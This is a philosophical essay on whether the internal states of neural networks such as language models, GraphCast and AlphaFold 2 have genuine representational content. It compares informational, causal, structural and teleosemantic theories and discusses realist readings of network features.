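If networks with different designs and training data all developed the same internal structure, a natural explanation would be that the structure comes from the world. Researchers can use linear probes to recover the locations of cities from the activations of Llama 2, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, but this doesn't show that the three models share a structure. They train a separate probe for each model, and each probe can compensate for differences in how the models arrange the information.

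A more direct method is to list, for each item in a collection, the items whose activations are closest to it, and measure how much the lists from two networks overlap. Huh and colleagues used this method to support their Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They found that more capable vision models were more alike. They also gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, and found that better language models agreed more closely with the vision models. But the agreement between language and vision reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. With lists of ten neighbours, that would mean fewer than two in common on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

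Even a perfect match would leave open what the networks are sensitive to. Suppose one network has a state that rises with a city's latitude, and another has a state that falls with its average temperature. Both networks will put Oslo, Berlin, Rome and Tunis in the same order, with similar distances between them. But Quito is almost on the equator and so high up that its average temperature is close to Rome's. The temperature network will put it next to Rome, and the latitude network will not. A comparison of only European and North African cities would miss this difference. To find it, researchers have to vary latitude and temperature separately and see which one each network's states follow.

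The same structure can fit two sets of labels equally well. Yetman describes a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples of colour codes with the names of the colours. The model then had to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had paired codes and names at random. In another version, they rotated the colours so that every code had the wrong name but the relations among the colours stayed the same, and the model did just as well, at 36%. It could evidently use the arrangement of the colours under either set of names, so the arrangement alone does not determine which point stands for red.

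## What would give internal states content

Patel and Pavlick's language model did as well with rotated colour names as with the usual ones, so the arrangement of its states did not tie any of them to red in particular. Theories of content explain what could tie a state to one particular thing. Each theory therefore implies an account of what a quasi-representation lacks, though on some theories it lacks nothing that content requires.

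City locations make a good test case. Suppose that when a language model reads "Warsaw", one of its internal states, which we can call the location state, takes a value that a simple probe converts to about 52 degrees north and 21 degrees east, and that the state takes suitably different values for Madrid and Tokyo. Researchers have found states of this kind in several models, and *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues changed them. Moving the activations away from the values that fitted a city's true coordinates made the models much worse at naming the city's country. Moving them towards better values helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could. The location state therefore has structure, fits its target and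 plays some role in processing, which is enough for a quasi-representation of where cities are.

### Information and causes

On informational theories, a state represents something by carrying information about it. Under Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and some background conditions, it is certain to be so. Looser versions require only that the state make it more probable. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models meet important conditions from each of the leading theories of representation. For informational theories, they appeal to the success of probes.

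The location state passes the looser test easily, but it passes Dretske's only if the background conditions exclude cases such as Paris, Texas. The state also carries information about a city's climate, its time zone and the words that tend to occur near its name, so the disjunction problem arises. Dretske's solution was that a state represents what it carried information about towards the end of a learning period, so it can later occur by mistake. For a language model, the learning period would presumably be training, but during training the location state carried information about words as well as places.

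On causal theories, a state is about whatever causes it in the right way. Dennis Stampe proposed that a state represents what it would be causally correlated with in optimal conditions. Jerry Fodor compared different causes of the same state. Both zebras and mules painted to look like zebras can trigger a person's concept of a zebra. The painted mules trigger it only because zebras do, but zebras would trigger it even if nobody had ever painted a mule. For Fodor, this one-way dependence makes the concept about zebras.

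A text-only language model has had no direct contact with Warsaw, which seems to be a problem for any causal theory of content. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. The octopus has never come across a coconut, and Bender and Koller think it has no way of connecting the word "coconut" to actual coconuts.

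Goldstein and Levinstein reply that Warsaw does affect the model, through a long causal chain from the city to travellers and mapmakers, and then to text. They add that a causal theory has to be flexible anyway. In an example of Stampe's, a barometer reading represents a coming storm, although a drop in air pressure causes both. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that people also depend on long chains, for instance when they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books, but concede that a text-only model depends on such chains for everything, while people do not.

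Williams also notes that people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This difficulty matters less for the location state, because Warsaw is in the same place wherever the writer is.

The chain's length is a smaller problem than the fact that the state responds to Warsaw's location only by responding to patterns of words. If every writer had mistakenly put Warsaw on the Baltic coast, the state would have matched their mistake. By Fodor's test, then, the state seems to be about word patterns. But the same reasoning would make a person's zebra concept about images on the retina, since zebras trigger it only through such images. A common answer is that zebras produce very different images in different lights and from different angles, and these images have little in common except the zebra. If so, a similar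 answer is available for the location state. Train timetables, weather reports and Polish novels use very different words, and a model that draws on all of them to place Warsaw is responding to something they share.

Some experimental evidence suggests that networks can learn the structure underlying their data. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 study in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences generated by a hidden process. The networks' activations came to match the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the states of that process. An octopus with the same ability might work out a good deal about the islands. On a causal theory, it would still need the right causal connection to coconuts, but that connection could be indirect.

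### A match that the system exploits

Structural theories hold that internal states get their content from the relations among them. The location states for Warsaw, Berlin and Madrid are arranged roughly as the cities are, so together they form something like a map. Because structural matches are easy to find, Williams requires the system to exploit the match, and splits this requirement into two conditions.

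One condition is causal sensitivity, meaning that later processing must depend on the relations among the states. Nicholas Shea, a philosopher whose theory Williams draws on, gives the example of neurons that might differ slightly in colour. Someone could find a mapping on which their hues matched something in the world, but the match would fail this condition because nothing in the brain responds to differences in hue between neurons. The other condition is success relevance, meaning that the system's success at its tasks must depend on how closely the relations among its states match relations in the world. Distances among states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances among its states, the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

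Place cells in a rat's brain are the standard example of a match that may meet both conditions. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other. In several models of route planning, the brain uses these links to find a short path to a goal before the rat sets off.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether language models use the location states in this way, because they changed the state for one city at a time. A better test would change the distance between the states for Warsaw and Berlin, then ask the model whether Berlin or Madrid is nearer to Warsaw and see whether its answer changed. Williams does find suggestive evidence for another relation, between countries and their capitals. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a model answers a question about Poland's capital, certain layers add a vector that turns the state for "Poland" into one that produces "Warsaw". When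 they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it shifted "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this was only part of how the model found capitals.

Success relevance is harder to establish because word statistics also contain a rough map. The model might rely on a match with these word patterns, which would make the match with real geography a side effect. Accidental matches are also more likely in large networks. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations grows with model size. When Gröger and colleagues allowed for this, many of the reported similarities between different models disappeared.

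Williams proposes adjusting a model's internal states to fit either the real world or the word patterns more closely, and seeing which change improves the model's performance more. This experiment can separate the two only where they differ. For example, the word "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the country's capital. For locations, a good case is Reno, Nevada, which is farther west than Los Angeles, though many people assume the opposite because Nevada is east of California. Researchers could adjust the model's internal state for Reno to fit a position farther west, as on the map, or farther east, as in the common mistake.

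Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on what the model is supposed to do. Repeating a common mistake may be a success if the task is to predict text, but it is a failure if the task is to answer questions correctly. Chen and colleagues scored their models on correct answers, although the models had learned only to predict text, and did not test any rival to the map. Their results therefore don't establish that the models exploit a match with real locations. The structural theory can't settle the matter without an account of a system's tasks.

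### Training as a source of function

According to teleosemantics, a state is about whatever it has the function of carrying information about, and it has that function because of its history. Frogs, for example, have an internal state that makes them snap at small, dark, moving objects. Earlier frogs with this state caught more flies and left more offspring, which explains why today's frogs have it. When a frog snaps at a pellet, the state fails to do what it was selected for.

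Philosophers in this tradition disagree about what the frog's state represents. Karen Neander thought that in toads the content of such a state is "small, dark, moving object", because the state's function is to respond to such objects. Shea bases the content on what explains the behaviour's success, which is that the objects were usually flies, or at least nutritious. Neander's approach implies that the location state may be about the word patterns that trigger it, while Shea's implies that it is about whatever explains why using the state works.

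Shea's account combines several of the older ideas. A state can be connected to the world by correlation or structural correspondence, and the connection fixes the state's content if it helps explain how the system achieves certain outcomes. Some process must have stabilised these outcomes, meaning that the system tends to produce them now because they had good results before. Williams lists the three processes that Shea allows: natural selection, learning from feedback, and a contribution to the survival of an individual system. Training is a kind of learning from feedback.

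Goldstein and Levinstein also think training is enough like natural selection to give states functions. Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce error, as natural selection keeps traits that help animals reproduce. They do not think it matters that mutations are random while training changes the weights in a direction that reduces error. Both processes set a standard by which a system can do well or badly.

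Coelho Mollo and Millière use teleosemantics to answer what they call the vector grounding problem, which is whether the numbers inside a language model are ever about anything except language. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state is about something if it carries information about that thing and a process of selection kept it because carrying that information helped.
2. People write about the world they live in, so text carries information about the world, and so do the states of a model trained on it.
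3. Developers fine-tune chatbots, meaning that they train them further, to give answers that are helpful, harmless and factually accurate. This keeps states that help to produce accurate answers.
4. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is.
5. Therefore, some states of fine-tuned models are about the world.

The location state seems to fit. Suppose fine-tuning rewards the answer that Warsaw is east of Berlin, and the location state helps the model give that answer. Then fine-tuning preserves the state because the state matches the cities' positions.

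*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the third premise. It describes training as word prediction from start to finish, so any implicit beliefs a model had would be about statistical links between tokens. This fits pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue existing text, but it fits fine-tuning less well. In one common fine-tuning method, Williams explains, people compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict which they will prefer, and its scores guide further training. A false answer can be very likely as text and still get a low score because it is false.

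*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) raises a different objection, that fine-tuning is too marginal a procedure to determine whether a language model's states have content, since the model's impressive abilities come mostly from pre-training. Defenders of the argument reply that whether a system's states have functions doesn't depend on how well the system performs, since some very simple organisms have states with functions. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it has an odd consequence for the location state. Pre-training may have produced the state and settled nearly everything it does, yet the state would be about cities only after fine-tuning, a short final stage.

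The consequence does not follow if pre-training can also provide functions that concern the world. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it can, because representing the world may be a good way to predict text. A model that had captured some physics could predict a physics textbook more easily. Similarly, Warsaw's position affects what people write about its trains, weather and wars, and a single location state might help predict all of this text more efficiently than separate word patterns would. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this only tentatively, and mainly for tightly constrained domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps a network predict legal moves.

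### Word patterns, human beliefs or the world

A paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, accepts teleosemantics for the sake of argument and reaches a different result. It concludes that the states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as people express these in text and in their judgements of a model's outputs. One way to spell out the reasoning is this:

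1. A state represents what selection favoured it for carrying information about.
2. Pre-training favours states that help to predict the next word, so it favours information about which words go together.
3. Fine-tuning favours states that help to produce answers people approve of, and people approve of answers that match their beliefs.
4. Therefore, neither stage favours information about the world itself.

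The second premise relies too heavily on what training rewards to determine what a state represents. Natural selection favors frogs only for leaving offspring, but a frog's visual states are about flies, or small dark objects, because the states help the frog reproduce by responding to these. Similarly, a state could help predict words by fitting the positions of cities. The premise would therefore need separate evidence that the location state helps by fitting word patterns instead, which Williams's experiment would test.

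The third premise has a similar weakness, because people's beliefs about Warsaw mostly come from maps, and those who judge a model's answers can look up the facts. A child who learns geography from a teacher also gets approval for answers that match the teacher's beliefs, but we would still say the child has learned where Warsaw is.

People's mistakes make the premise more plausible. Suppose that nearly all text puts Reno east of Los Angeles and that the people who judge the model's answers agree. Training will then favour a location state that puts Reno too far east, and will shift even an accurate state in that direction. People's beliefs, rather than Reno's actual location, explain which state survives. The state's value for Reno is accurate if the state is about human beliefs, but wrong if it is about locations. Williams makes a similar point with an imaginary case in which Poland moves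 its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" predicts text correctly but is wrong about Poland.

A defender of content about the world can say that the state has the same function for every city, and that training gave it the wrong value for Reno. Similarly, a pupil whose teacher makes this mistake ends up with a false belief about Reno, not a true belief about the teacher. This description is natural when mistakes are rare. But "where people believe the city is" fits both the thousands of successes and the exceptions, so the training history doesn't clearly favour either description. This is another case of the disjunction problem, like the earlier example of the horse in poor light.

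If the ICML paper is right, the location state still has content. It represents word patterns or beliefs, and it quasi-represents the locations of cities. Whether a state is only a quasi-representation can therefore depend on the target. The paper also argues that a system can deal competently with the world without having states directed at it, at least where understanding is concerned. This fits Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel's view that aboutness is not needed to explain successful predictions.

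In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant defends a related conclusion about whole models, that a language model directly represents a class of appropriate linguistic production, which its makers have constructed, rather than the world. Like Duede's claim about deep learning models, this would not settle what any particular internal state is about.

The content may also match none of the obvious candidates. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of AI states may be partly or wholly "alien", because training puts networks under pressures very different from those that shaped human concepts. The location state might fit some mixture of distance, ease of travel and shared history that is useful for prediction but has no name in any human language.

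The ICML paper's argument does not extend to every AI system. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer models that control robots after training on images, language and movements together. A robot that reaches for a cup succeeds only if its internal state matches the cup's actual location, regardless of what anyone believes or writes about it. AlphaFold 2 also has a more direct link to its subject than a chatbot does, because it learned mainly from laboratory measurements of protein shapes. If training can give any network's states content, AlphaFold 2's pair matrix is a strong candidate for having it.

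### A copy of AlphaFold 2 with no history

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel imagine an AlphaFold 2 that comes into existence by chance, without any training. It is a hard case for theories that rely on history. This could happen if a fault in a computer's memory happened to write exactly AlphaFold 2's program and weights. The copy's weights would have no connection to the original's training, unlike those in an ordinary download, which are there because of that training.

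When both systems receive the same protein, an entry in each one's pair matrix takes a value that corresponds to a distance of 8 ångströms between two amino acids, and both predict the same shape. On a theory that ties content to training history, the original represents the amino acids as 8 ångströms apart, while the copy represents nothing. If the real distance is 12 ångströms, the original has misrepresented it, but the copy has made no error, even though its number fits the protein just as badly. No test of the two systems' behaviour or internal states could reveal this difference.

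The two systems succeed equally often, so it seems that the same explanation should cover both. If only the original has content, content can't be part of that explanation. Both have states with the same structure, fit and role, so their quasi-representations would explain their success. This is a good reason for Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel to want the weaker notion, because it applies to both systems on every theory of content.

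A history theorist can object that the copy does not succeed at anything, because success requires a task and, on this view, the copy has none until some process gives it one. Its outputs match the shapes of proteins, but biochemists set that standard. The history theorist can also say that content explains why the original's outputs reliably match proteins, whereas the copy's match them by luck. But Leplin's point about tennis players applies here too, because luck explains how the copy came to exist, not why its prediction for the next protein will be right.

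The same problem arose for human minds in 1987, when Donald Davidson described a creature philosophers now call Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of Davidson, which walks to Davidson's house and greets his friends. Davidson concluded that the duplicate would have no thoughts, because it had never learned its words or met the people it seemed to recognise. Many readers find this hard to believe and use the case as an objection to theories that make content depend on history.

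Some defenders of those theories accept the conclusion. David Papineau, for instance, treats teleosemantics as a discovery about what representation is, like the discovery that water is H₂O. An imaginary liquid that looked and tasted like water would not refute the chemistry, and on this view an imaginary duplicate does not refute teleosemantics. The comparison works less well for AI, because an engineer could actually build a machine by writing in its weights without training it. The engineer would have to choose the weights deliberately, though, and could not do this on the scale of AlphaFold 2.

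Shea's reply is less drastic. As Landau and Keren report it, Swampman has no settled content at first but can acquire it by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback. A language model that appeared by chance could do the same if someone trained it further. The copy of AlphaFold 2 is a harder case, because its weights stay fixed while it runs, so it learns nothing from its predictions. It might still acquire content through survival, the third of Shea's processes. If a laboratory kept the copy because its predictions proved accurate, and would have deleted it otherwise, the fit between its states and real proteins would help explain why it still existed.

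Another reply gives up history altogether. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that states in AI systems get their functions from people's purposes. A system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. Each part has the function of doing whatever it contributes to this, even if nobody knows what that is. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because it contains minerals that form tiny, fracture-resistant plates. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but on this account forming them was the minerals' function, because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

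On this theory, the copy's states gain content as soon as a biochemist uses the copy to predict the shapes of proteins. If an entry corresponds to 8 ångströms when the distance is 12, it fails to make its contribution and so misrepresents the distance. The theory also avoids the dispute about pre-training and fine-tuning, because it implies that the location state in a chatbot that people use for geography questions is about locations, whatever the chatbot's training rewarded. One argument for the theory is that researchers who look inside networks usually want to explain how the networks perform their present tasks, which may differ from what past training rewarded.

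The drawback is that content can change while the network stays the same. If a polling firm used the same chatbot to predict what the public believes about geography, the chatbot's location state would be about those beliefs. This makes the state more like a fuel gauge, whose content also depends on people, although nobody has to read the state or even know it exists. Egan's pragmatic account of content gives human interests a different role. Deployment functions don't settle whether a network's states are about anything independently of people.

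Theories based only on a system's present organisation avoid these complications. On a structural theory that doesn't derive a system's tasks from its history, the copy has content immediately if it exploits the match between its pair matrix and real distances. This is the most natural conclusion about the copy, but such theories still need some other way to determine what its task is.

### Content without a mind

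A state with content need not belong to a mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system can have such states without understanding language or being conscious. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires, which would also require stable dispositions to act. They note that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly satisfy some of the conditions for representation.

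Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, asks how a language model's states differ from those of an industrial controller, which engineers also tune until it guides behaviour successfully. On a teleosemantic theory, the difference may be only one of degree. That is acceptable if content requires only a function and a standard of accuracy, but it will seem absurd to anyone who expects content to bring understanding. Another commenter, Wolfgang Stegemann, rejects the whole approach because he thinks no causal relation could amount to meaning. Some theories of content also imply this, including some on which representation depends on conscious experience.

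The table lists what each theory would add to a quasi-representation to make it a representation, and whether AI systems can contain quasi-representations that are not representations.

| Theory | What may be missing | Quasi-representations that are not representations |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Nothing, on the loosest version, because fit already carries information | None |
| Causal | The right causal link to the target | None among states with the link; temporary if a system can acquire it |
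| Structural | Use of the relations among states | None among map-like states that the system exploits |
| Teleosemantic, evolution only | An evolutionary history | Permanent in AI systems |
| Teleosemantic, including training | Selection for carrying the information | None among suitably trained states; temporary in a chance copy that someone trains further |
| Shea's combined account | An outcome that selection, learning or survival has stabilised | Temporary |
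| Deployment functions | A purpose for which people use the system | Temporary, until someone uses it |
| Consciousness-based | Conscious experience | Permanent, unless the system becomes conscious |

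## When a realist reading is warranted

"Realism" about a network's internal states can mean any of three separate claims, and only one of them concerns content. A realist about neural networks therefore does not have to wait for philosophers to agree on what gives a state content, which they may never do.

GraphCast's cyclone feature illustrates all three kinds of realism. A realist about parts claims that the feature is a distinct working part of the network, a pattern of activations that later layers use and that researchers can change while leaving the rest alone. A realist about structure claims that the feature and its relations to other states match the atmosphere itself, including weather not in the training data. A realist about content claims that the feature is about cyclones, so it would be wrong if it were active over a calm sea.

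A quasi-representation needs structure, fit and a role in processing. If GraphCast has one, that supports realism about parts. If the fit also extends beyond the data, that supports realism about structure too. Neither finding settles whether realism about content is warranted.

### Evidence for parts, structure and content

In 1983 the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that experimenters have good reason to believe in an entity if they can manipulate it to produce observable effects, even if they doubt the theories about it. Nanay (2019), in *Entity Realism About Mental Representations*, takes this view of mental representations and stays neutral about whether representational theories of the mind are right. Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini similarly claim that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate neural representations.

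Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies that these arguments still depend on theory. The most common kind of brain imaging in this research measures blood oxygen, from which researchers have to infer neural activity. An electrode measures a single neuron's voltage more directly, but not all neural activity is representational. By Thomson and Piccinini's own criteria, a representation also needs content and a suitable function. Drayson argues that the experiments are at best evidence for theories that include representations.

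Engineers can read every activation in a network exactly, but the cyclone feature is not one of those activations, so they still have a milder version of the problem with brain scans. A sparse autoencoder constructed the feature from the 512 activations at each node, and an autoencoder with more or fewer features might have divided them up differently. The Hurricane Ida experiment is therefore better evidence of a working part than the autoencoder's list of features is. Drayson's point about content doesn't weaken this evidence, because a quasi-representation doesn't need content.

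Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a stronger argument from success. They hold that a network's success with new cases would be miraculous unless its activations corresponded at least roughly to entities in the world, and they call the activations representations in that sense. They also think a network's implicit theories are a useful guide to the scientific structure of its task. But correspondence is a kind of fit, so their argument would establish realism about structure without settling whether the activations have content. The network that predicted orbits without any sign of Newton's law is a reason to be cautious about relying on the implicit theories.

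Realism about content needs the most support. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a conference abstract, casts doubt on whether the best theories of representation in animals apply unchanged to current AI systems, which mostly learn from texts and photographs that people made. Philosophers could adapt those theories or write new ones for networks. But according to the abstract, a completely new theory might have so little to do with cognitive science that researchers could no longer justify borrowing its methods to study AI.

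### A reading for selective realists and anti-realists

Scientific realists usually hold a semantic thesis, that scientific claims are true or false, and an epistemic thesis, that the claims behind successful predictions are probably close to the truth. Before applying his view to AI, Rowbottom (2022) argued in *Can Meaningless Statements Be Approximately True?* that realists can accept that some scientific discourse is neither true nor false and still keep all of the epistemic thesis. Quasi-representation applies a similar idea to networks. It keeps the inference from success but does not require anything inside the system to be about the world.

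In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel write that selective realists and anti-realists can both accept the notion of quasi-representation, because it has a thin reading. The best-known selective view is John Worrall's structural realism, from 1989. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects, assuming that light is a vibration in an elastic ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept his equations. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was right about the structure of light but wrong about its nature.

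A selective realist about GraphCast would believe only in what produces its good forecasts. That might include the way wind and pressure vary together inside the network, because it matches a relation in real storms, but it would exclude features that merely follow the layout of the mesh.

Anti-realists such as van Fraassen still believe what a successful theory implies about observable things. People can see storms and feel wind, so an anti-realist can accept that GraphCast's states match real cyclones, including one that went unseen over an empty ocean. But the same anti-realist could accept only that AlphaFold 2's pair matrix matches the readings of laboratory instruments, because nobody can see the distance between two amino acids.

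The sentence "GraphCast quasi-represents cyclones" can therefore commit people to quite different things.

| Reading | What one has to believe | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | Some states match the storms in ERA5, and the forecast depends on them | Whether the match holds for other storms |
| Anti-realist | The match holds for observable storms, recorded or not | Whether any state matches unobservable processes behind the storms |
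| Selective realist | Relations among the states match relations among those processes | What the processes are like in other respects |

None of these readings requires the states to be about cyclones.

It is less clear whether a notion weak enough for both sides to accept can still explain success. Suppose GraphCast correctly forecasts a hurricane's path five days ahead. Both sides can say that its states matched the storm at the start and then changed roughly as the storm did. This is a real explanation because it accounts for why GraphCast succeeded where a network with scrambled states would have failed, and because it could be false.

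But it doesn't explain why states that matched the storms in the training data also match new ones. A selective realist can answer that the network captured relations in the atmosphere that hold for new storms too. An anti-realist will say that the match has lasted so far and that not every regularity needs an explanation. That reply still leaves the coincidence that troubles defenders of the no miracles argument, but in the network's hidden states instead of its outputs.

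Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel are therefore right that both sides can accept quasi-representations, but each side uses the term for a different conclusion. Both sides share an account of how the network produces its successes, and the realist adds an account of why those successes continue.

Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, thought machine learning might lead to the triumph of anti-realism. They described a network's outputs as "naked predictions", numbers with no interpretation in terms of what exists. Networks do come without an interpretation, but researchers can sometimes add one afterwards, as they did for the cyclone feature, and then test it. An interpretation that passes weakens the case for anti-realism, but doesn't settle the choice between the anti-realist and selective realist readings.

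### Explaining success without content

Egan holds the view closest to Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel's. Egan's simplest example is an adding machine. One mapping groups the machine's physical states into types, which are the vehicles. Another assigns numbers to the types, so that the states assigned 2 and 3 cause the state assigned 5. A theory of vision has vehicles of the same kind. For Egan, the theory proper includes the mathematical function the system computes, the steps and structures it uses, and how its states vary with the surroundings. Egan holds that these are enough to explain why the system succeeds, and that content is a "gloss" theorists add for practical purposes, such as connecting the mathematics with the ability they set out to explain.

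The purpose affects the choice of gloss. Egan thinks purpose can even settle the dispute about the frog, since "fly" suits a study of how frogs live and "small dark moving thing" suits a study of how their eyes work. A forecaster might label GraphCast's feature "cyclone" and a physicist might label it "rotating air around low pressure". On Egan's view, they needn't disagree about how the network works.

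Mace and Roskies object in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that vehicles and content are hard to separate in practice. Neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for signals that correlate with what they already take to be the content, then revise both guesses together, sometimes moving from single cells to whole populations. Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan will have to treat vehicles as pragmatically as content or become a realist about both.

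The objection also applies to probes, which researchers train on labels, but it is weaker against sparse autoencoders, which divide activations into features before anyone labels them. Even when researchers need a label to find a state, the state would exist without the label, and their need for the label doesn't show that the state has content.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standards for when content explains something and argues that Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition meets them. Heemskerk argues that content in this case helps to distinguish one brain state from another, and that changing the content would change how, or how well, the system recognises faces. The content also depends on what the cells encode and what the system can decode from them, regardless of which description the researchers find convenient. This is a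 serious challenge to the idea that content is always a gloss. But a quasi-representation can also encode facts that later stages decode. Someone who doubts that encoding and decoding amount to aboutness can therefore accept the case study and still say that quasi-representations explain the result.

Krakauer and Ramsey are more sceptical about states in the brain. Sprevak and Fallon report that Krakauer and Ramsey think evidence for a neural representation should depend on how higher-level operations "consume" the state. *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation* argues on similar grounds that a neuron's reliable response to a stimulus is not evidence that it represents the stimulus, even when researchers measure the response with information theory. It accepts representations at higher levels of analysis. Krakauer and Ramsey think causal mediators explain the neural findings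 equally well.

The best reply is that success is a relation between a system and its surroundings. If GraphCast were run on measurements from a planet exactly like Earth except that it spins the other way, so that its storms turn in the opposite direction, its forecasts would presumably be poor. Yet every activation would still pass its influence on through the same weights. So a list of causal mediators can't fully explain GraphCast's success on Earth. *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism* argues more generally that cognitive neuroscience has to consider how internal states relate to distant things, because it tries to explain behaviour that is sensitive to the environment.

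Krakauer and Ramsey could accept this and add that a mediator that matches storms is still a mediator. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel would have no reason to object, because such a mediator may well be a quasi-representation. The two sides would disagree only if someone called it a representation.

There is also a practical reason to use the word "representation." *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that when neuroscientists call a neuron's activity a representation of a face, this gives them a convenient justification for ignoring everything between the face and the neuron. People who study GraphCast also go straight from the feature to the storm, ignoring the instruments and the physics-based model in between. This shortcut is reasonable as long as the feature fits the storm well, but it can hide a problem when the state really tracks a step in between, such as the stain on a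 hospital's slides.

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond defends realism about representational explanation without defining representation, and asks instead what scientists gain from the notion. Someone who found a computer on a beach would probably think of its electrical states as 1s and 0s, because they could then use logic to model the circuits. Researchers do something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the Sun and Moon. They describe one of its parts, a pin in a slot, in terms of the Moon's uneven speed across the sky. Richmond argues that talk of representation helps scientists because it lets them project the structure of one thing onto another.

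The projection is a good guide only if the two structures match. Thinking about the Moon helps with the pin and slot because that part makes a pointer speed up and slow down, as the Moon does. Projecting Newton's law onto the orbit network would have misled people. Quasi-representations could therefore explain when Richmond's method works. Richmond might answer that scientists can check for the match directly and don't need a name for states that have it. That is fair for a single device, but a general argument from success needs a term for what successful systems have in common.

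### Learning from mistakes

Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argue that some successes and failures require content. In their example, Alice waits at a bus stop because she remembers that a bus comes at 9:05, but the company cancelled the service the day before, so waiting will not get her to the university. If she were rational and understood her situation well enough, she would choose something likely to work. Since she isn't irrational, she must have misrepresented her situation.

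Bielecka and Miłkowski extend the argument to brain processes that people are not aware of. A rational agent learns from its mistakes, and they explain its growing success by the growing accuracy of its representations. They think only something with content can become more accurate in this sense.

They also concede that simple tracking, such as a bacterium's movement towards food, may not need representation, and that a control system can adjust its model through negative feedback without being sensitive to what the model is about. On their view, a system becomes sensitive to content when it checks its model against several sources of feedback.

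GraphCast falls on the simple side of this line because a separate training procedure compared its forecasts with ERA5, and GraphCast itself detected no mistakes. Its training explains why its states came to match the weather more closely, without assuming that those states have content.

A language model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and revises its plan is a harder case. One can still describe this as a mismatch between an internal state and a new input, followed by a change of state. But Bielecka and Miłkowski also want to explain why an action was reasonable. A state that is about nothing could explain why Alice waited, but not why it was reasonable for her to wait, as her false belief does. If the language model's first plan was reasonable in the same sense, quasi-representations cannot explain why it was. Someone who denies that such systems are rational agents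 will not think they need to.

### Reliable patches

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, holds that a system understands a property of something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the thing, and the model supports reliable predictions. Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is usually "fractured", meaning that their internal variables don't match the natural variables of the subject and they rely on many locally reliable pieces where a scientist would want a few general principles.

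The mathematics of a common type of network shows how this can happen. If each unit replaces negative totals with zero, the network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within region k its output is

f(x) = A_k x + b_k,

where A_k and b_k are constants for that region. With a single input, the whole function is a series of straight lines joined end to end. Freeborn trained a small network on 262,144 points from a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater, and the surface it learned consisted of flat patches.

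Suppose a network is trained on examples of y = x² between 0 and 1, and it approximates the curve with ten line segments of equal width whose endpoints lie on the curve. Its error in that range never exceeds 0.0025. If the last segment continues in a straight line past x = 1, the network outputs 2.9 at x = 2, where the correct answer is 4. The network matches the curve closely between 0 and 1 without having anything that corresponds to squaring. AI weather models that do well on ordinary storms and badly on record-breaking ones may have a similar limitation.

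One reply is that internal variables that seem misaligned may only need a better reading, as when the Othello network's board became easy to decode with the labels "mine" and "yours". Another is that human science also uses patches. Physics-based weather models use separate approximations for clouds and other processes too small for their grids, and meteorologists don't conclude that the models get nothing right. These replies reduce the contrast with human science, but the straight lines still fail at x = 2, so a realist about structure should claim a match only over the range where someone has tested it.

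### Conditions for a realist reading

The tests that rule out trivial matches can also serve as conditions for a realist reading. The system must use the state, a simple mapping fixed in advance must connect the state to its target, and the match must hold under interventions and in conditions unlike those in the training data.

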